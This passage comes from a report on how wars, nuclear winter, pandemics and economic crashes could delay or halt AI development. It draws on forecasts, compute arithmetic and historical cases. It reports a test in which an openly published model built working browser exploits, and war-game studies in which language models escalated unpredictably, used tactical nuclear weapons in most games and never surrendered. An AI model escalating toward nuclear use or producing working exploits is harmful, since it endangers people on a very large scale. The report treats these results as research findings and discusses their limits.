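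A crash of that kind would probably end the building boom, but not AI research. When the telecommunications bubble burst after 2000, many companies went bankrupt, but their cables stayed in the ground and others bought them cheaply. But AI chips lose their value much sooner than cables do, so a crash that lasted ten years would waste most of them. Governments could take over the funding from private investors if they thought their security depended on AI.

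The models are the hardest part to destroy. A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. If each parameter occupies one byte, a model with a trillion of them takes up about a terabyte. It fits on a single hard drive, and 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it while it runs. Many companies publish their models for anyone to download, so copies exist all over the world, including copies of dangerous models. Bogaart and her colleagues describe a test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

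### How far the surviving chips would go

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said some of these models advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

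We can use this figure to estimate how quickly survivors could train such a model again. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed at a common level of precision. Then 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and complete 10<sup>26</sup> in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The last column of the table shows a model that needs 100 times as many operations:

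| Surviving chips | Share of a stock of 20 million | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>28</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 8 years | 790 years |

These times are for chips with fast connections to each other, which usually means they are in one place. Epoch AI lists a single data center with the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and the computing power of the largest data center has doubled about every seven months. If just one of today's largest data centers survived with its power supply and some of its staff, the staff could train another model like those of 2026 within weeks.

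But this would only restore what AI companies can already do, and superhuman AI might require far more computing power. Survivors would then have to build more chips or find more efficient methods. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a task that takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations now would take 10<sup>26</sup> in a little over four years.

Survivors would also have stored models to improve. Kaplan compared several generations of models and found that abilities can rise a great deal with almost no change in pretraining loss, which measures how well the pretrained model predicts text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general ability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which also takes computing power, but survivors could start from a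 saved model instead of training one from scratch.

Research would still slow down, because people need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research computing power)<sup>0.45</sup>.

If the amount of labor stays the same and only 1 percent of the research chips survive, progress continues at about 13 percent of its earlier speed. The next table shows how many years of progress the world would lose if the number of chips stayed at the reduced level until the industry had recovered:

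| Research chips that survive | Speed of progress | Progress lost in a 5-year recovery | Progress lost in a 10-year recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 10% | 35% | 3.2 years | 6.5 years |
| 1% | 13% | 4.4 years | 8.7 years |

The formula is meant for ordinary changes in research budgets, so its results for a hundredfold loss are very rough. They could understate the slowdown, since coding agents also run on chips and losing chips would reduce the supply of labor as well. On the other hand, companies could shift chips from serving customers to research.

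If a disaster destroyed the chip factories but no data centers, companies would keep all their chips but get no new ones. If the number of chips they hold instead grew 2.5-fold a year, they would have about 16 times as many in three years as today. The formula implies that without that growth, they would then be making progress at 29 percent of the speed they would otherwise have reached. AI would continue to improve, perhaps as fast as it does now, but progress would no longer accelerate. Losing Taiwan alone would therefore count as a delay by this report's definition, unless the rest of the world failed to replace its factories for many years.

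### What earlier shocks did to research

Covid-19 caused the deepest global recession since the Second World War, cutting world output by about 3 percent in 2020, but AI research hardly paused. OpenAI published GPT-3 that May, and in November Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes. According to earlier editions of the AI Index, private investment in AI more than doubled in 2021. Investment fell by about a quarter in 2022, when interest rates were rising, but OpenAI still finished training GPT-4 that summer.

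AI had unusual advantages in this crisis because its researchers could work from home, data centers need few staff, and lockdowns increased the demand for computing. The pandemic also killed well under 1 percent of the world's population and damaged no equipment. It shows that AI can withstand a global recession, but it is weak evidence of how AI would fare in a pandemic that killed one worker in ten.

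The chip shortage from 2020 to 2023 happened because demand grew faster than supply, so it is a poor test of how AI would fare after an invasion of Taiwan, which would make supply collapse. Chipmakers were selling more than ever during the shortage, with worldwide sales up by about a quarter in 2021. Carmakers had to stop assembly lines and built millions fewer vehicles than planned, but Nvidia's annual data center revenue rose from about $3 billion to $15 billion in three years, partly because it bought another company, Mellanox. Cars mostly use older and cheaper chips, and customers who wanted AI chips could pay more for scarce capacity.

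The world wars were much more destructive, and they delayed some science and technology but sped up research with military value. In August 1914, the German astronomer Erwin Freundlich was in Crimea to photograph a solar eclipse and test Einstein's prediction that gravity bends light. Russia interned him when war broke out, and British astronomers did not carry out the test until 1919. In 1939 the BBC shut down its young television service for almost seven years. By contrast, the Manhattan Project employed more than 130,000 people, and the United States exploded the first atomic bomb less than seven years after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission.

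Governments now treat AI as a military technology, so a war would be more likely to increase its funding than to cut it. The United States built the atomic bomb during a war, but in factories and laboratories that no enemy could bomb. Germany, which was under heavy attack, never came close to building one.

German industry also shows that production is easier to destroy when it is concentrated in a few plants. Arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944 despite the bombing, partly because manufacturers could repair machines and spread the work over many sites. Aviation fuel came from a small number of large plants, and when the Allies focused on bombing them in 1944, output fell by more than 90 percent within about five months. AI chips come from a similarly small number of plants, but a data center can use the same chips for years, while an air force burns its fuel in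 days.

### Does the whole industrial base have to go?

In one online discussion, a commenter argued that most nuclear wars would not slow AI much. If many developed countries survived, they might even speed up their AI work because they would see it as a new means of protection. The commenter thought that only a war that wrecked all of the computing industry, the power supply and the world economy could stop AI development, and that such a war would carry nearly as great a risk of human extinction as AI itself.

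Lost trade and damaged power grids could delay both China and the United States, as the commenter expected, without stopping either, because a delay requires much less damage than a halt. A country that lost its trade and much of its electricity could still run the chips it had, but it could not easily make new ones, because no country produces all the machines, chemicals and designs that an advanced chip factory needs.

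How long that would last depends on how many countries still traded with each other. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States all survived in working order, they would have most of the necessary skills and could probably replace Taiwan's output within five to ten years. A country working alone would need longer. In 2014, China began a huge national program to build up its chip industry. Ten years later, even in peacetime and with access to many foreign suppliers, it still had no machines of its own that could print the finest patterns in mass production.

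The first commenter is therefore right that a halt requires damage in several regions at once, but exaggerates how complete the damage has to be. A war could leave most of the world's factories standing and still halt AI development if the surviving countries no longer traded, had lost most of their installed chips, and needed their remaining engineers to restore food, water and power. A smaller war that left the United States or China with most of its data centers would probably only delay it.

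### How quickly civilization might recover

The number of deaths is a poor guide to the effect on AI. A pandemic that killed 10 percent of people evenly across the world would leave every factory intact, while a nuclear war that killed the same number might destroy most of the chip industry. Still, the size of the surviving population sets a limit on how much specialized work people can do. This table starts from today's 8.2 billion:

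| People killed | Survivors | When the world last had that many people | Years to regain today's population at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion | About 2015 | 11 |
| 50% | 4.1 billion | About 1975 | 70 |
| 90% | 820 million | The mid-1700s | 231 |

The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly 14 percent of its population, and the fighting ruined much of its industrial west. It still recovered quickly enough to test an atomic bomb four years after the war and launch the first satellite eight years after that. It had help from captured German engineers, stolen American designs, and factories it had moved east out of the invaders' reach. If 10 percent of humanity died, a determined government somewhere would probably be developing frontier AI again within a decade.

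No industrial society has ever lost half its people. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population around 1350, and Europeans kept their technology and invented the printing press about a century later. But most of them were farmers who could feed themselves, whereas a modern city depends on thousands of specialists elsewhere. There is some evidence that industrial places can recover from physical destruction. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) found that most Japanese cities returned to their earlier place in the country's distribution of population within about 15 years of the American bombing. But the rest of Japan could help rebuild them, and a global disaster might leave no undamaged region to help. A halt in AI development of one or several decades seems plausible in this case.

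If 90 percent of people died, industry might never return. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considered extinction unlikely even after a loss of this size, but people could survive without ever making computers again. Some Indigenous peoples of the Americas lost around 90 percent of their population after 1492, and their states never recovered. But Europeans were conquering them at the same time, so we cannot tell whether they would have recovered from disease alone.

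Brian Tomasik reviews several opinions on recovery in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). The economist Robin Hanson thinks that if survivors could share innovations and grow as fast as early farmers did, they would reach today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, puts the chance that humanity would never recover from a nuclear war that killed most people "on the lower end". The philosopher Stuart Armstrong also expects recovery, because people usually form governments again and many skilled people would survive, for example in submarines.

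Hanson's figure is an upper limit for a very severe collapse. Early farming populations doubled roughly once every thousand years, so 820 million people growing at that pace would need about 3,300 years to become 8.2 billion again. Populations with modern medicine and crops have grown much faster, and the survivors would not need 8.2 billion people to make computers. Tomasik himself considers it implausible that they would fail to relearn industry, given all the written records, but he is less sure they would have the resources and social organization to rebuild it. He points out that poor countries often take a long time to industrialize even with peace and trade.

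*Why safety is not safe* (RWallace, 2009) warned that humanity may have only one chance to develop advanced technology, and a long forum debate about the resources followed. Some participants feared that survivors with simple tools could not reach the remaining ores and fuels, because earlier generations had used up everything near the surface. Others replied that ruined cities would be full of refined steel and copper, making them better mines than any natural deposit. The reply is convincing for large objects such as bridges and buildings, at least until they rust, but less so for rare metals scattered in small amounts through billions of devices. Energy may be less of a problem than the pessimists assumed, because the world still has about a trillion tons of coal in proven reserves, some of it close enough to the surface for open mines.

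A collapse of this kind could last long enough for today's AI to be lost. Hard drives usually fail within a decade or so, and the surviving chips would stop working within a century. Later generations might have books about neural networks but no working model. They would still know that machines can learn, which people in 1950 could only guess, so they would know which experiments were worth trying.

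### Whether the contest would return

If AI development can resume, the dispute over it can too. On balance, Tomasik expects people would then be less willing to compromise. Wars tend to bring public money for new technology, a willingness to take risks to get it first, and hostility that makes cooperation difficult. He notes that countries have usually built nuclear weapons because of a conflict with a rival. Disasters of many kinds make war more likely, so he thinks they would also make a reckless race for AGI more likely. People who are hungry or afraid also have less attention for the interests of others.

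Tomasik also considers reasons for hope. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, researchers divided boys at a summer camp into two groups that became enemies, then gave them problems that neither group could solve alone. The boys cooperated and the hostility faded. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another one. A poorer world might also develop AI more slowly and have more time to think about the risks, though he adds that fewer people would be free to do so.

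We cannot infer from one summer camp how ruined nations would behave, and the history of the world wars supports both sides. The bitterness left by the first war helped cause the second. After the second, the United States, West Germany and Japan became allies, while the United States and the Soviet Union, which had fought on the same side, built enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other. This suggests a contest over superhuman AI could return with different opponents. Tomasik calls the overall effect uncertain, and his argument is strongest for disasters that one country deliberately inflicts on another, because a natural pandemic would leave survivors with fewer reasons for revenge.

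If a catastrophe left only a few data centers and one or two advanced chip factories, an agreement to limit AI would be easier to enforce, because inspectors could watch those sites far more easily than they could track 20 million chips today. But the first country to rebuild its chip industry might be years ahead of everyone else, compared with a few months now. Its rivals would have more to fear from waiting, and a strike on its only factory would be more effective. The commitment problem would therefore favor war more than it does today.

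A setback could even make de Garis's war possible, by giving the Terrans enough time to organize. If superhuman AI would otherwise arrive around 2030, a disaster that delayed it until 2045 would give people 15 more years to form movements for and against it. They would already have seen what the AI of 2026 could do, and many would have lived through a catastrophe that made mass death easier to imagine.

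## How plausible is a great-power or nuclear war

A war over Taiwan is the most likely of the wars that could interrupt AI development, but on its own it would probably only delay progress. A large nuclear war could halt it, but forecasters consider such a war much less likely.

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 "superforecasters" about wars of different sizes. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They all answered between March and May 2024. The table gives the median forecast and, in parentheses, the range that contains the middle half of the answers:

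| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan by 2030 | 25% (10–45%) | 19% (4–31.5%) |
| Fighting between China and the United States kills 500 people by 2030 | 10% (1.3–30%) | 6% (2.8–14%) |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years, by 2045 | 5% (1–18.5%) | 1% (0.15–2.3%) |

A quarter of the experts put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 18.5 percent or more. Very few participants came from East Asia, a gap that matters most for the first two rows.

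### A blockade or invasion of Taiwan

The newest official assessments suggest that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in the next year is less likely than many people had expected. In March 2026, US intelligence agencies reported that China did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) quotes their report as saying that Chinese officials know an invasion would "carry a high risk of failure". Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) contrasts this assessment with the Pentagon's statement in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for the island by 2027. Both can be true, because an army may prepare for a war that its leaders have not decided to start.

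By October, US officials thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). One reason is President Xi Jinping's purge of the armed forces, which has left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that used to have seven. Hõbepappel (2026), in *Where There Is No Will*, adds that the Chinese military has not adopted the joint training it would need for a blockade or an invasion. But Hõbepappel also mentions that Xi may have dismissed the top general, Zhang Youxia, for considering an immediate attack infeasible, in which case the purge removed an advocate of caution.

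The other main reason is Taiwan's 2028 election, which some Chinese officials hope will produce a friendlier government. If the Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth consecutive term, the US officials expect Beijing to consider using force more seriously. The danger may therefore have moved from 2027 to 2028 or later, when many forecasters also expect AI to overtake human professionals.

Metaculus users considered a blockade much more likely than an invasion. In autumn 2025, the 858 forecasters on *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) gave a full-scale invasion a 15 percent chance by 2028. On a related question, about 90 forecasters gave a full-scale blockade a 40 percent chance by 2030 and 70 percent by 2035. A blockade is easier to start than an invasion, and China could lift it if the risks grew. Still, 70 percent seems high for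 something China has never tried against the main island, and these forecasts predate the 2026 intelligence assessments.

Surveys that count how many experts expect a war can sound even more alarming. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight experts in November and December 2025, and 70 percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. This doesn't make an attack 70 percent likely. If every respondent had thought an attack 55 percent likely, all of them could have said they expected one. Some earlier forecasts may also have been too high. The forecasting group Sentinel put the chance of an attempted invasion before 2027 at 10.5 percent, and none had occurred by early December 2026.

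A blockade of Taiwan could stop its chip production without damaging any factories, because the island imports more than 95 percent of its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. The factories could restart once fuel and chemicals arrived, so a blockade lasting a few months would cause a short delay. An invasion could wreck the factories or scatter their engineers, which would make the delay much longer.

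### A conventional war between the United States and China

The survey's threshold of 500 deaths is low for a war between great powers, since sinking two destroyers could kill more people than that. A war over Taiwan would probably kill far more. In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The United States, Taiwan and Japan usually defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops.

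Whether an invasion becomes such a war depends on the American response. In an older forecast on Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022), users put the chance of a military response at 65 percent. The survey implies a lower chance of a deadly clash. Even if every such clash between the United States and China began with an invasion of Taiwan, the experts' figures would give a 40 percent chance of 500 deaths after an invasion, and the superforecasters' figures about 32 percent. The gap could come from forecasters expecting a limited American response, or from different people answering the two questions.

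The Straits Times' sources also disagreed about how much the 2028 US presidential election matters to China. Three thought Beijing might wait for the result because American voters increasingly dislike military action abroad. Another thought China sees both American parties as largely united on Taiwan. President Trump has held back a roughly $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and called it a negotiating chip, which could make China less certain that the United States would fight.

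A conventional war with China would do little direct damage to American AI. China has few non-nuclear weapons that can reach the American mainland, where most of the world's AI chips are, so it would have to rely mainly on cyberattacks and sabotage.

The greater danger is a war that spreads to other countries in the chip supply chain. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and machines that chipmakers need. Both countries host American bases that China might attack. If Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all stopped production and the fighting lasted for years, the world could lose most of its ability to make new AI chips, and the delay could turn into a halt. A short war confined to Taiwan and the surrounding seas would not have this effect.

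In a survey by Aylward and colleagues, more than 40 percent of respondents expected another world war within ten years, meaning a war among great powers on several fronts. Of those, 43 percent thought it would most likely start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea.

A conventional war could also become nuclear. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham added nuclear weapons to their scenario in *Confronting Armageddon* (2024) and ran it 15 times. The pressure to use them was greatest when the Chinese team's invasion was about to fail, because the team feared that defeat would bring down the Communist Party. American success on the battlefield could therefore raise the risk of nuclear use.

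### A large nuclear exchange

Participants who gave higher forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, after they made their forecasts. Participants with lower forecasts stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that deterrence gives leaders a strong reason not to. Some also argued that killing 10 million people would take a large attack on major cities, which they thought unlikely even if a nuclear war began.

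Experts have sometimes overestimated the danger. In 2005, the Lugar Survey asked 79 specialists in national security and the spread of nuclear weapons about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. The median answer was 20 percent, and no attack happened. This single miss is a slight reason to give more weight to the superforecasters. But their record comes mostly from questions that resolved within a year or so, and nobody has a track record of predicting nuclear wars.

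The survey also allows a rough estimate of how much of the nuclear risk comes from Taiwan. The median expert's forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would rise 2.3-fold, to about 11.5 percent, if the expert learned that China would invade Taiwan by 2030. Multiplying this by the 25 percent chance of an invasion gives 2.9 percentage points, more than half of the total 5 percent risk. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives about a third of their total. These figures are approximate because the medians come from different groups of respondents. Williams and colleagues also caution that such a change in a forecast does not measure cause and effect. An invasion might partly be a sign that relations were already worse than people had thought.

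A catastrophe that killed 10 million people would not necessarily halt AI development. A war between India and Pakistan could pass that threshold and leave nearly all of the world's AI chips untouched. In another forecasting tournament, in 2022, Karger and colleagues asked about a war closer to the size needed for a halt, in which nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity. The median forecast for such a war by 2050 was 3.4 percent among 12 experts and 1.8 percent among 88 superforecasters, or about 0.12 and 0.06 percent a year.

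If the risk of nuclear war is 0.12 percent a year, the chance that one comes before human-level AI is about 1.2 percent using Metaculus users' median forecast of 7 years until such AI. The chance is about 4 percent using the 24-year median from experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed. If the annual risk were five times as high, these chances would rise to about 6 and 17 percent. A nuclear war is therefore unlikely to come first in any of these cases, though a 17 percent chance is far from negligible.

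The size of the war matters as much as its probability. A few nuclear weapons used against ships or bases would leave almost all of the AI industry intact. A full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia or China could halt AI development through its direct effects alone. It would destroy cities, power plants and ports in the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, and world trade would probably collapse.

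Nuclear weapons could also damage the industry without killing many people at first. An explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can disrupt power grids and electronics over a huge area. In 1962, an American test over the Pacific put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away. It is uncertain how badly a pulse would harm a modern grid. The Electric Power Research Institute (2019), which works for the electricity industry, expected regional blackouts rather than the loss of the entire US grid. If that is right, such an attack would delay AI by months or perhaps a few years.

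### Nuclear winter

After a full-scale nuclear exchange, countries that were not hit would still have millions of AI chips. Whether they could keep developing AI would depend largely on how much food they could grow.

The heat of a nuclear explosion can set a large part of a city on fire. If enough of it burns at once, the fires merge into a firestorm, and the rising air carries soot upward. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But almost no rain forms in the stratosphere, which begins about 12 kilometers above the ground in the middle latitudes. Sunlight heats the dark particles there and lifts them higher, so they can stay up for years.

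The soot blocks part of the sunlight, and the ground below cools. Rainfall declines and growing seasons shorten. A single summer frost can ruin a harvest, so crops may fail even where the average temperature stays well above freezing. Countries with too little food would stop exporting it, and people far from the war would starve.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in the journal *Nature Food*, estimated the results by combining a climate model with models of crops and fisheries. The table shows four of their six scenarios:

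| War | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Deaths from the attacks | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 million tons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 16 million tons | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 million tons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
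| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 million tons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The world's crops would provide about 7 percent fewer calories in the smallest war, up to 50 percent fewer with 47 million tons of soot, and about 90 percent fewer in the war between the United States and Russia. In an earlier paper, *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) modeled 150 million tons of soot and found an average global cooling of 7 to 8 degrees Celsius, compared with their figure of about 5 degrees at the depth of the last ice age.

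Several assumptions push the famine estimates up. Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade stops and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. The largest war they modeled also uses more warheads than the roughly 3,500 strategic weapons that the United States and Russia keep deployed. But the estimates leave out radioactive fallout, the collapse of fuel and fertilizer supplies, and fighting over the remaining food.

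The main scientific dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from the smallest war in the table, with 100 weapons. The fires produced about 3.7 million tons of soot, not much less than the usual estimate of 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometers, where rain would soon remove it. When the team put 5 million tons directly into the upper atmosphere, their climate model showed about as much cooling as earlier models had, so the two groups agree fairly well about the effects of soot that gets that high.

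Robock, Toon and Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had modeled a suburban area with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too soon. They also objected that the model left out the heat that water vapor releases when it condenses, which helps smoke rise. The Los Alamos team responded by simulating fires with more fuel and still found little soot at great heights. Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that the result depends heavily on how densely the fuel is packed. With dense fuel, soot did reach the stratosphere, but it blocked sunlight for about four years instead of the 8 to 15 years in other models.

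Real fires have not settled the question. In 1991, Carl Sagan and other scientists warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might disturb the climate far beyond the Persian Gulf, but most of the smoke stayed low and the wider effects were small. Smoke from forest fires in British Columbia in 2017 behaved more as nuclear winter models predict. It entered the stratosphere at about 12 kilometers, and the sun's heat lifted it to 23 kilometers within two months. But neither case involved a burning city, and the Canadian smoke held a tiny amount of soot compared with any scenario in the table.

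The newest official assessment is *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It describes major uncertainties at every step, from the amount of flammable material in modern cities to the response of farms and fisheries, and calls for research groups to compare their models. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027.

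These uncertainties matter most for a regional war, such as one between India and Pakistan. If the Los Alamos team is right, AI development would continue almost as before. If 5 million tons of soot did rise, hundreds of millions of people might starve, but rich countries could probably feed themselves and keep their data centers running. A regional war would threaten to halt AI only if it were one of the larger ones and most of its soot reached the stratosphere.

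The critics' arguments are less reassuring about a full exchange. Even if only a tenth of the soot in the largest scenario rose high enough, that would be 15 million tons, close to the second row of the table, in which more than 900 million people go without food. Together with the destruction of American and Russian cities, a famine on that scale would probably be enough to cause a halt.

A great-power or nuclear war would probably not end AI for good. Tomasik and Cotton-Barratt (*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, 2024) both expect the surviving powers to be more hostile and more inclined to rush toward powerful AI.

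### How AI could make such a war more likely

AI could affect the risk of nuclear war without being superhuman. It could do so through the speed of decisions, errors in warning and command systems, and a country's fear of losing the weapons it needs to retaliate.

A missile launched from Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. After officers detect and check the launch, a president might have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. AI that recognized a launch faster could give leaders more time. But if AI also helps an enemy plan and carry out attacks faster, commanders may automate more of their own work to keep up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may shorten response times in this way and add complexity to systems that people already struggle to understand.

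Warning systems have failed before. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved hundreds of missiles. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

Even a very good warning system needs someone like Petrov, because most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a system gives one serious false alarm every ten years, a rate of 10 percent a year, and never misses a real attack. If the probability of a real attack is 0.25 percent a year, close to the experts' forecast for nuclear catastrophes, only about 1 alarm in 41 is real. AI could reduce false alarms. But engineers have no data from real nuclear attacks to train it on, so it would have to learn from simulations and might fail in situations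 they left out.

The experts in the survey put the chance of an "inadvertent" nuclear explosion by 2030 at 1.3 percent. In this scenario, a country wrongly believes it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. If the experts learned that this would happen, their median forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would triple. Superforecasters gave it only a 0.1 percent chance, but they would also triple their forecasts.

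In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is meant to prevent a machine from launching missiles on its own authority, but a leader could still act on an AI system's mistaken summary of radar data. Officers who have seen a system give good advice many times may not question it the next time, especially if they have only minutes to decide.

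Researchers have used simulations to test how language models might behave in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let models run eight imaginary countries. All five models tended to escalate unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model ever chose to surrender or fully give in.

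These games are weak evidence about a real war. The models could probably tell that they were playing a game, nobody would die if they chose badly, and the rules listed nuclear attacks among the available moves. There were also only 21 games, and small changes in the instructions might change the results. Most importantly, no government is known to let a language model make such decisions. The experiments are still a good reason not to use these models as crisis advisers without much more testing. A more useful experiment would measure how real officers decide when an AI system gives them bad advice.

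A country that fears AI will expose its submarines and mobile missiles could also prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, which would make false alarms more dangerous. The Pentagon says China is already moving toward such a policy, though AI is not the only reason. But the survey gives this mechanism little support, since the median participant would not change their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe if submarines became easier to detect.

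Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, compare these dangers with the more familiar danger of armed robots. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions. They think autonomous weapons are unlikely to do that soon because of the cost of building enough of them, and they see a much greater risk in using AI in or around nuclear forces.

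Nobody has measured how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war. Cotton-Barratt suggests that, without knowing more, one might consider a tenfold increase about as likely as a tenfold decrease. Because the current risk is low, the two would not cancel out. If the annual risk is now 0.24 percent, it would become either 2.4 or 0.024 percent, which average to about 1.2 percent, five times today's level. The tenfold range is only an illustration, but it shows why uncertainty about AI's effect is itself a reason for concern.

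### When a war is about AI

A war over Taiwan's political status would be an intermediate catastrophe, while a war to stop a rival's superhuman AI would be the contest over superhuman AI itself. We can tell them apart by asking whether the attacker would still have gone to war if it had expected the rival's AI to be unimportant.

By this test, a nuclear war set off by a faulty AI warning system is still an intermediate catastrophe, because nobody is fighting over who may build AI. An attack on Taiwan's chip factories to keep the United States from reaching superhuman AI would be part of the contest over AI, even if the attacker gave national unity as its only reason.

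The test is clear in principle, but outsiders may be unable to apply it, because leaders tend to announce whichever motive sounds best. Historians have had the archives of 1914 for generations and still disagree about how much Germany's fear of Russia's growing strength led it to war. An assassination in Sarajevo started the crisis, but that fear may help explain why German leaders were willing to risk a war. Fear of American AI could play the same part in a crisis over Taiwan. China might invade after an election it disliked, and do so in 2029 rather than 2035 because it expected American AI to make a later invasion hopeless.

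The hardest case to classify is an attack by a government that fears a rival's AI will soon be able to find its nuclear-armed submarines. The government may be worried about that one surveillance system or about the rival's whole path to superhuman AI. The same data centers could support both, and the government might not distinguish between them.

The forecasts for Taiwan, for fighting between China and the United States, and for nuclear catastrophe don't separate wars by cause, so each includes both wars over AI and wars fought mainly for other reasons. If AI were the decisive motive in a quarter of the possible wars between the United States and China, the experts' 10 percent chance of deadly fighting by 2030 would include a 2.5 percent chance of a war over AI and a 7.5 percent chance of a war with another main cause. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it will probably change as AI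 improves. A forecast made in 2024, when few governments expected superhuman AI soon, may therefore understate the risk of a war over AI even if it was right about everything else.

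## Pandemics and other pathways, and how they compare

An engineered pandemic could kill as many people as a large nuclear war without damaging any chip factories. AI might make such a pandemic more likely, since the best models now outscore virologists on tests of practical laboratory knowledge.

### Why people fear engineered pathogens

As Joy warned, an engineered virus can copy itself and spread from a single release. If every infected person infected three others and nothing slowed the spread, one case would lead to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and 3.5 billion in the twentieth. Real epidemics slow down long before that because people avoid each other and survivors become immune.

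Natural diseases show how bad an epidemic can be when few people are immune. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. The 1918 influenza killed roughly 50 million people, 2 to 3 percent of humanity. An engineered pathogen might be worse, because evolution favors viruses that spread, whether or not they kill, while a person might try to make one that both spreads and kills. Forecasters disagree about how hard that would be.

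A laboratory could also cause a pandemic by accident. The influenza strain that appeared in 1977 closely matched strains from around 1950, and many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. It killed an estimated 700,000 people.

### What has kept attacks rare

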